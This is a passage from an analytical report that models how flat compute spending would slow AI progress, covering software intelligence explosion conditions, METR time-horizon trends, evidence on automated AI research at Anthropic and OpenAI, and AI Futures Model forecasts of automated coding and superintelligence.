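### Researchers on a flat budget

The calculations so far treat experiment compute as the only input to research, but labs have also been hiring quickly. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. In an appendix, they add researchers to the ideas law, giving staff a weight of about two-thirds and experiment compute one-third, based on earlier estimates for OpenAI. They find that if hiring continued, halving compute growth would cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%, instead of 50%.

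With the same weights, limiting compute growth to price-performance gains slows algorithmic progress much more if hiring also stops. When compute grows fourfold a year and staff 1.6-fold, the formula gives algorithmic progress of 2.1-fold a year. If compute growth falls to 1.4-fold a year but staff keeps growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress eventually falls to 1.5-fold a year and k is 2.9. If hiring stops too, algorithmic progress falls to 1.1-fold a year and k is 4.8.

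That is worse than the 4.1 that comes from slowing everything in proportion, because as chips get cheaper, a flat budget buys 1.4 times as much computation each year but only the same number of researchers, or fewer if salaries rise. A lab could keep hiring by moving money from chips to salaries, but its compute would then grow by less than 1.4-fold a year. Unless AI systems take over much of the research, flat spending is closer to the case without hiring than to the proportional slowdown.

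Both values of k describe the long run. The same lag applies, so a milestone due soon after the slowdown would be delayed by much less than a k of 4.8 implies.

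## Whether automated research could replace the missing compute

A flat budget pays for the same number of human researchers every year, but it could pay for a growing number of AI researchers. If better software lets each AI researcher run on half as many chips, a lab can run twice as many of them on the chips it already has. This larger group can then improve the software again, which makes the AI researchers both better and more numerous. A software intelligence explosion would happen if this loop made AI progress accelerate without more hardware.

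### The condition for acceleration

The loop adds researchers, but the remaining ideas get harder to find. We can see which effect is stronger by replacing experiment compute with total research effort in the ideas law from the previous section.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and nothing else limits progress. Research effort is then proportional to software efficiency, A, and the growth rate of A becomes

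g = c A^(λ−b),

where c is a constant, λ measures how strongly research output responds to effort, and b again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is greater than b. Economists usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/b is the return to research. It is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

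In both cases in the table, λ is 1 and software efficiency starts out tripling every year, or doubling every 7.6 months.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Time taken if r = 1.25 | Time taken if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7.1 months | 8.3 months |
| Fifth | 4.1 months | 16.5 months |
| Tenth | 2.0 months | 39 months |
| All ten | 3.4 years | 17 years |

If efficiency kept tripling every year, ten doublings would take 6.3 years. If r is 1.25, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 4.6 years, so some limit not included in the formula would have to stop the acceleration before then.

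With flat spending, though, the stock of chips isn't fixed, because computing power still grows 1.4-fold a year. The number of AI researchers grows with both hardware and software, so even if r is below 1, progress settles at a steady rate instead of fading away:

g = ln 1.4 × r / (1 − r)

At r = 0.8, software efficiency would eventually improve 3.8-fold a year. An r of 0.77 would be enough to maintain threefold annual progress. Automated research could therefore keep algorithmic progress at its old rate without causing an explosion, as long as AI systems could do everything that research requires.

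*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. The compute needed to run AI at a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading labs grows 2.4-fold. That gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The earlier central estimates Tadepalli collects range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. r exceeds 1 in 56% of Tadepalli's simulations and, judging from the interval, exceeds 0.77 in about three-quarters of them.

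Tadepalli's second condition is that AI must take over new kinds of research tasks quickly enough that the tasks only humans can do don't hold back the rest. He adds it because many mediocre researchers may not be able to do the work of one excellent researcher. Using METR's time horizons, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. At that rate, AI's abilities are growing more than three times as fast as the loop requires, though the uncertainty is again wide.

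Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli cautions that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The second condition also rests on the assumptions that the lengths of 96 METR tasks represent all of AI research and that length is what makes a task hard to automate. The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments.

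### When experiments need chips

A lab that runs a hundred times as many AI researchers doesn't get a hundred times as many chips for testing their ideas. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which the previous section introduced. A standard formula for research effort is

R = [½E^ρ + ½N^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where E is experiment compute, N is the amount of research labour and σ is the elasticity. The equal weights are an assumption. If E and N both start at 1 and compute stays constant, extra labour has the following effects.

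| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35-fold | no limit |
| 1 | 10-fold | no limit |
| 0.83 | 6-fold | 32-fold |
| 0.7 | 3.7-fold | 5-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0 | no increase | no increase |

Whitfill and Wu work out when the loop can keep software progress accelerating, which depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, λ must still exceed b. If it is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's weight in the formula must exceed b, which is harder to satisfy. If it is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling, and software progress can keep accelerating only if b is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. But progress would then accelerate even with a constant human staff, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

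Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of the elasticity, 2.58 and approximately zero, are on opposite sides of this dividing line. When they used only data from recent years, only data from DeepMind or a different statistical method, the first version still gave elasticities between 1.5 and 2.8, and the second stayed close to zero or below it. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the first version's estimate fell to 0.89, low enough to imply a ceiling.

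The first version also fails a test that Whitfill and Wu propose. If raw compute were the right measure of experiments, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate, but doing so changes it completely. This favours the second version, in which AI researchers couldn't make up for missing near-frontier experiments.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson responds to the objection that limited compute would hold back automated research. Elasticities from the rest of the economy imply that unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress by a factor of between 2 and 100. Davidson thinks a limit below 10 is implausible because a lab with abundant labour could design better and smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of its code, while a washing-machine factory has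 few comparable ways to use extra workers.

Economists also usually estimate these elasticities from cases where the ratio of workers to capital varied by about a factor of two. Automated research could change that ratio by many orders of magnitude, and the new workers could be smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher, and the median answer was six times.

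Better algorithms also let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. If software efficiency doubles, the lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Davidson points out that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past decade, even though the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments shrank because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. This weakens the possible objection that only near-frontier experiments matter.

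That is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck, in which labour can't substitute for experiments at all, but weaker evidence against a moderate one. Labs were hiring quickly over the same decade, and some of the measured progress came from using known methods in larger training runs, so a shortage of experiments could have slowed research without showing up in the overall trend.

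Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. If so, compute would barely restrict the early stages of an explosion but could end it later. He gives a 10–40% chance that AI could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He bases this range mostly on judgement and conversations with AI researchers, so it is best read as one informed opinion.

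*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) shows how much the answer depends on whether compute is counted as a research input. Suppose software efficiency improves threefold a year while compute grows 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. If staff is the only research input, the return to research, r, is about 1.3, which is enough for acceleration. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, the combined r is about 0.96. AI labour can increase only the remaining third, so the return that determines whether progress accelerates is about 0.3.

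The same data can therefore support or rule out an explosion. Ho and Whitfill argue that better evidence has to come from experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much progress they make. This experiment would also help show how much flat spending would slow research.

### What automation had achieved by late 2026

Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leading" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude collaborated on or led at least 90% of the work, but wasn't fully autonomous in any area.

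IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorting them into 378 detailed categories. Anthropic used Claude to investigate how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model to rate the degree of automation. The index therefore relies partly on Claude's assessment of its own work, but the rise since February is too large for modest grading errors to explain.

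The index measures who does the work, not how much faster research gets done. If AI made 26% of the work instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be larger, because Claude helps with most of the remaining work too.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity boost from using Claude. Even if that figure is accurate, it amounts to only 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a more than ninefold increase over those 16 points.

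Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the actual return was probably further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. The threshold is also approximate, since it is based on assuming that research inputs and software efficiency both grow threefold a year.

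The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), estimating that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He interprets OpenAI's data as showing that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, and as of September 2026 he saw no sign that AI progress was speeding up.

A later METR report on Anthropic challenges that last point. It found that progress accelerated in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, as quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* on the economics blog Noahpinion. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, Anthropic has acknowledged that its pace could be twice what it was in 2024–2025.

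If both numbers are right, AI assistance adds progress equal to about 80% of the old pace. In the example with threefold algorithmic progress, cutting compute growth from fourfold to 1.4-fold directly removes 42% of the old pace, so AI assistance might more than make up for the loss. But the 80% is explicitly a guess, and the evidence comes from one company, with METR relying on Anthropic's internal capability index and other unpublished data.

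AI assistance also uses rapidly growing amounts of compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. At that rate, a researcher would spend about $150,000 over 250 working days.

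A lab on a flat budget couldn't repeat this increase without taking money from experiments or salaries. The amount of AI labour it gets for the same money could still grow about 3.5-fold each year if hardware price-performance improves 1.4-fold and running efficiency improves at Tadepalli's rate of 2.5-fold. That growth is fast, but much slower than in 2026.

More AI labour doesn't guarantee more discoveries either. METR tested six AI models on a long-running contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which contributors had already achieved a 33-fold speed-up. It estimated that each further 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours of work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. The test was hard because the models started from a program that people had already optimised heavily.

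### Slowdowns before and after automation

Before AI can do most research, a flat budget limits both labour and compute. Once AI does the research, labour grows as hardware gets cheaper and software gets more efficient, so flat spending restricts only the part of research that depends on experiments.

The next table compares long-run rates of software progress when spending is flat. The calculation uses a return to research of 1, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, and an elasticity of substitution of 1. If w is labour's weight in research, software efficiency improves by a factor of 1.4^(1−w) a year with a constant human staff and 1.4^(1/(1−w)) a year when AI does all the labour.

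| Labour's weight in research | Yearly software progress with a constant human staff | Yearly software progress when AI does all the labour |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| One-half | 1.2-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Two-thirds | 1.1-fold | 2.7-fold |

With a weight of two-thirds on research staff, automated research nearly maintains the old threefold rate. The slowdown factor, k, is 1.8, almost the same as if algorithmic progress had continued unchanged. With a weight of one-third on staff, k is 3.0. Nobody knows which weight is closer to the truth. Ho and Whitfill give two-thirds of the weight to compute, while Whitfill's later paper on time horizons gives two-thirds to staff.

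If labour is harder to substitute for compute, automation still helps for a few years. At an elasticity of 0.83, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort sixfold. Suppose this increase comes just as spending levels off, and research effort then grows only 1.4-fold a year. If λ and b are both 1, software would stay ahead of its old trend of threefold growth a year for about three and a half years. A milestone that was two years away on the old trend would arrive 1.5 years late, compared with 3.8 years late under the same slowdown without the extra labour.

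If automated research sped up progress enough, AI could reach the milestone before compute became a serious limit. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They are estimating what happens after AI has fully automated AI research, not when that will occur.

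Some observers think automation will arrive before spending levels off. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI could fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised if full automation weren't close by the end of 2028, unless AI is deliberately slowed down. On the sharp-drop path described earlier, compute growth falls after 2028, so automation on his schedule would come just in time to soften the slowdown.

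If spending levels off before research is automated, slower progress also delays that automation. Labs then spend longer in the period when a flat budget pays only for a human staff of constant size, and automated research can't make up for the missing compute until that period ends.

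## Delays in the length of task that AI can complete

To turn a slowdown factor into dates, we need a measure of capability with a steady past trend. The main candidate is the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, which Whitfill and colleagues used in their November 2025 forecast. In their model, horizons grow in proportion to compute. The model fits the years up to 2025 fairly well, but horizons have since grown faster than it can easily explain.

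### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues start from two observed trends. METR's 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's R&D compute grew exponentially from 2018 to 2025. OpenAI doesn't publish its compute, so they reconstructed it from tax filings and Epoch AI's spending estimates. To convert dollars to FLOP, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them.

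The model assumes that the horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(AC)

Here A is software efficiency, C is training compute, and F can be any smooth function. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

growth of Y = h × (growth of C + growth of A),

where growth means growth on a log scale, and h is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%.

Algorithmic progress follows the ideas law described earlier, with experiment compute as its only input. In the long run, A therefore grows L/b times as fast as experiment compute. If training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute, they grow at the same rate as the total, G, and

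growth of Y = h × (1 + L/b) × G.

Up to this point, h could change as models improve. But if horizons and R&D compute both grew at constant rates, h must have been constant too. If h stays constant, halving the growth rate of R&D compute halves the growth rate of horizons.

If h is constant, F is a power law, and every tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that h is about 0.45, so that factor is about 2.8.

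The model assumes that compute is the only limit on research, so adding researchers, human or AI, makes no difference. This rules out a software intelligence explosion, and Whitfill and colleagues accept that their forecasts would no longer apply if one began.

### A test on two families of models

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether h is constant using Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Within each family, the models were trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. If h is constant, a plot of log horizon against log compute should be a straight line, with the same slope for both families. The researchers ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks.

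The test has 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. After giving each combination of model and benchmark its own starting level, Whitfill and colleagues found that a single slope explained most of the remaining variation, with an R² of 0.906. But extra compute lengthened horizons less at the top of the range.

One possible reason is that Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same text. The ratio of text to model size therefore varied, and some models used their compute less efficiently than others. Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute needed to train a model that predicts text equally well. This raised the R² to 0.949 and removed some of the flattening.

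They don't consider the result decisive, since it comes from only two model families, Llama and Qwen. It also tests only the link between effective compute and time horizons. The data can't show whether algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does, and most of the predicted delay depends on that.

The slope h also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. Dividing the growth rate of horizons by h gives the growth rate of effective compute, and subtracting the growth rate of training compute leaves algorithmic progress of 3.5-fold a year (95% interval about 2-fold to 37-fold). Unlike estimates based on text prediction, this one includes improvements made after pre-training.

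### The forecast under OpenAI's 2025 plan

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would then keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate and that computation per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018. On this path, compute growth stays close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows.

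The model predicts that AI will reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is seven years for a one-month horizon at 80% reliability, but only two years for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability.

Requiring higher reliability lengthens the delay because the extra progress has to happen after compute slows. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extends METR's trends without a slowdown. On the seven-month trend, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% postpones month-long tasks by about a year. In Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, the same change adds three years to the delay from the slowdown, so progress that would have taken one year takes about four.

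That implies a slowdown factor of about four in the later years. The same comparison between week-long and month-long tasks gives a factor of just under three. These figures are rough because the dates are rounded, but they suggest that OpenAI's 2025 plan already came fairly close to growing training compute only as fast as hardware gets cheaper after 2028.

Whitfill and colleagues tested how much the forecast depends on two of their assumptions. Adding human researchers changed it little, but letting h vary changed it a lot. A curve with diminishing returns fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and lengthened the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

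The delay grows because diminishing returns raise the compute needed to reach each horizon, so more of the progress falls in the period of slower compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues treat their main forecast as a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish at all, and as an upper bound if they increase. But a more flexible curve always fits at least as well, and the flattening in this one comes from a few large models. The seven-year figure is better evidence that the forecast changes easily than that the delay will be that long.

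### Horizons on a flat budget

OpenAI's R&D compute and the length of task its models can complete grew at nearly the same rate, so in this forecasting model task length doubles about as often as compute does. If compute grows 1.4-fold a year, each doubling takes about 25 months.

The table applies the same proportionality to other growth rates. The last column starts from METR's latest estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months. The calculation assumes that compute grew 3.3-fold a year before the slowdown, doubling every seven months, so the slowdown factor is 3.5 instead of the 4.1 that applies to fourfold growth.

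| Yearly growth in R&D compute | Horizon doubling time, if 7 months before | Horizon doubling time, if 3.6 months before |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold (no slowdown) | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| 2.3-fold (OpenAI's July 2026 plan) | 10 months | 5 months |
| 2-fold | 12 months | 6 months |
| 1.4-fold (flat spending) | 25 months | 13 months |

The latest estimate comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

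Month-long tasks, at 167 working hours, are about two doublings beyond a 40-hour week. At either pace, AI could complete these tasks before the end of 2027, so a slowdown after 2028 would not delay them. Tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, are 5.6 doublings beyond 40 hours. The next table shows when AI would reach 2,000 hours at 50% reliability, starting from 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The dates come from simple arithmetic, not a published forecast.

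| Doubling time before the slowdown | No slowdown | Compute slows at the end of 2028 | Compute slows at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | late 2029 | spring 2032 | late 2034 |
| 3.6 months | spring 2028 | spring 2028 | spring 2029 |

At the older pace, flat spending from the end of 2028 delays AI's ability to complete year-long tasks by 2.4 years, and flat spending from a year earlier delays it by five years. At the recent pace, the delay is either zero or about 11 months. These figures assume that the growth in task length slows as soon as compute growth does. Algorithmic progress would slow later, which would shorten the delays somewhat.

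Whether the recent pace will last until spending levels off therefore matters a great deal. That depends on why horizons sped up.

### The acceleration since 2024

METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The new tasks raised some earlier estimates, including GPT-5's by 55%. The first four rows below come from that release, and the last comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

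| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

METR's doubling time for task horizons was 196 days, or about seven months, over the whole period since 2019, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. If horizons had doubled every seven months after GPT-5, a 40-hour horizon would have arrived around August 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached roughly that level a year earlier.

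Growth in training compute doesn't seem to have sped up to match. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that recent improvements had come largely without larger training runs. METR's study of Anthropic, covered in the previous section, also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of that company's acceleration.

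This alone doesn't refute the model, because R&D compute includes experiments as well as training. But horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold a year, and in the model R&D compute would have to grow about tenfold too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew only about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the model predicts that horizons double every six months.

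Growth in compute alone probably can't account for the acceleration, even if labs shifted compute from training to experiments. If training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, experiment compute would have to grow about 40-fold a year to explain the recent pace.

This is also a problem for the derivation, because Whitfill and colleagues infer that h is constant from the steady growth of horizons, and that growth hasn't been steady. Proportionality might still hold when compute growth slows, if whatever sped up progress after 2024 was temporary or itself depended on compute.

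### Reinforcement learning and easily checked tasks

Reinforcement learning is probably the best explanation for the first part of the acceleration. Labs began using it heavily in late 2024, and it works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can on METR's tasks.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, estimates that the length of task that AI can complete is growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of compute. Toby Ord expected a slowdown for much the same reason.

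By November 2026 the predicted slowdown hadn't appeared in METR's estimates. The prediction covers another year, and labs can keep expanding RL while their budgets grow rapidly. If the prediction is right, time horizons would go back to doubling roughly every seven months even without a spending plateau, and a plateau would slow their growth further.

The gains may also be narrower than the trend suggests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's account of the November update, which included tasks that require more judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AGI depends on such abilities, time horizons on easily checked tasks could keep growing quickly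 while AGI remained much further away.

### Research compute and automation

METR's study of Anthropic found later evidence of acceleration. Its main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic based the index on one from Epoch AI.

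In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR left out research compute when it guessed that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has good reason to buy more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, compute contributes 45% of the extra progress on a log scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

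The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano reach a similar view, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much of it came from AI.

Compute is unlikely to explain all of the increase METR found. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year. With hardware getting 1.4 times cheaper each year, its compute would grow about 5.6-fold. If its R&D compute grew that fast, after growing fourfold a year before, progress would be about 1.24 times as fast under Whitfill and colleagues' model. That is a quarter of METR's increase. Anthropic may have expanded its research compute faster than its total compute, but the figures needed to check this aren't public.

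Flat spending would reverse the acceleration to the extent that research compute caused it. If AI labour caused it, labs could keep part of the gain on a flat budget, and the assumption that only compute limits research would already be wrong. Growth in time horizons would then slow less than proportionality implies.

However, automation can't explain the original speed-up. METR compares Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when horizons were already doubling about every four months. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more even in late 2025. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) reports that METR considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the acceleration, but METR doubted they could have sustained it.

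If progress across the whole industry had doubled in speed since October 2025, horizons should now double about every two months, but the latest estimate is 3.6 months. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. The study also included unreleased models, which METR's public estimates leave out. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos rather than a faster rate, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

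The size of Anthropic's acceleration is uncertain too. Lorica notes that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that including other labs' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

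### Limits of the measurements

Some of the acceleration could come from the measurements themselves. Time Horizon 1.1 included 31 tasks that take people eight hours or longer, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. Changing the set of tasks alone reduced the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Lee points out that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide that its apparent jump might have been a statistical artefact.

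Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues more broadly that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. These criticisms are good reasons to distrust the horizons as measures of what AI can do at work. They matter less for the trend, because the doubling time wouldn't change if every human time were too long by the same factor.

Measurement problems probably don't explain the whole acceleration. Horizons grew faster after 2024 on both the old and new tasks, and rapid growth continued when METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. The evidence that the doubling time fell is stronger than the evidence for any exact value.

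Naam estimates from company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark trends would predict.

Growth looks faster at 50% reliability than at 80%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's through the two points for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, which means it doubled about every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16.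 The fit is crude, and researchers may have given the agents different kinds of work over time, but it suggests AI became much better at hard tasks without becoming much more reliable on easy ones.

The gap between benchmarks and real work would matter much more if spending plateaued. If AI's time horizon is 33 times shorter on real work than on benchmarks, it needs about five more doublings to reach the same horizon in practice. Those doublings would take 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, but more than ten years if they double every 25 months.

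## Delays to automated coding and superintelligence in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model forecasts when AI will reach specific milestones, such as being able to replace a company's programmers, as well as when it will be able to complete tasks of a given length. It also accounts for the possibility that AI systems gradually take over research while compute growth slows, which the time-horizon forecast by Whitfill and colleagues excludes.

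### From chips and staff to an Automated Coder

The model starts with projections of the leading AI company's compute and human workforce. It allocates fixed shares of the compute to training, experiments and running AI coders.

Human and AI coders together supply the company's coding labour. As AI gets more capable, the share of coding tasks it can do rises along an S-shaped curve. The tasks it can't yet do limit the benefit of automating the rest, because extra labour on one task makes up for very little missing labour on another. Adding coders also brings diminishing returns, so a hundred times as many coders provide only about ten times as much effective labour.

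Coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments the company gets through, and neither can fully replace the other. The model multiplies this throughput by research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The best human researchers have about 3.7 times as much taste as the median one in the original settings. The product is research effort, R, which improves software efficiency, S, according to the ideas law described earlier:

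dS/dt = R × S^(1−b).

As before, b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The model measures capability by effective compute. More effective compute allows AI to do more of the coding and improves its taste, which in turn increases research effort.

The Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches a required level. In the December 2025 version, the AI Futures Project set that level by extrapolating METR's time horizons to the task length each forecaster thought an Automated Coder would need. The forecasters could also assume that each doubling of the horizon takes less extra capability than the one before.

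### From automated coding to superintelligence

After the Automated Coder arrives, human researchers still choose the experiments. The second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's research taste and makes all human researchers obsolete. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence and eventually the limits of what intelligence can achieve.

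The fastest versions of the third stage depend on taste. If better taste produces better AI quickly enough, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the last, even without extra compute or coding. That happens in 38% of the December 2025 simulations using the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters. With his median parameters, each doubling from taste alone takes 20% longer than the one before.

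More coding can't offset slower compute growth for long. Even unlimited coding labour would raise research effort at most 15-fold, because the company would run short of compute for experiments. In many simulations, the company therefore needs growing compute to reach superintelligence quickly, and in some of these, progress stops accelerating until the company gets more compute.

### The slowdown already in the default forecast

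Experiment compute currently grows about threefold a year in the model, but by default that growth slows to about twofold a year by 2030 if AGI hasn't arrived. Growth in the human workforce slows from twofold to 1.5-fold a year. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that growth in both inputs continues to slow later in the projection. This slowdown is one reason its forecasts have a long tail of late dates.

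The project's earlier work assumed a sharper slowdown. In Lifland's notes *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), training compute grows 4.5-fold a year until 2028, and then its growth slows to 1.55-fold a year by 2031. He took the lower rate from forecasts by Nesov and Dean. He also expected growth in the number of researchers to fall from 50% a year to 10% once companies reached the limit of what investors would fund.

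The AI Futures Project projected slower growth in compute and staff when it replaced its original 2025 model. This moved its forecast for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, about a year later. Counting experiment compute as an input to research added about another year.

### Halting compute growth in 2027 or 2029

One of the model's developers has simulated what would happen if training and experiment compute stopped growing. The simulations use the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. In them, an Automated Coder arrives by default in early 2030 and superintelligence 1.33 years later.

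In the AI Futures Model, if compute stops growing at the start of 2027, the Automated Coder arrives in 2039 and superintelligence takes well over five more years. If it stops at the start of 2029 instead, the Automated Coder arrives in March 2031, a delay of only a year, and superintelligence follows about four years later.

The developer also worked through the 2027 result by hand. In the model, ten times as much experiment compute produces 2.5 times as much research effort, so growth in experiment compute of two- to threefold a year raises research effort 1.3- to 1.55-fold. Labour matters less, since a hundred times as many human coders would only double research effort, or perhaps triple it with researchers included. Growth in staff therefore raises research effort 1.1- to 1.2-fold a year.

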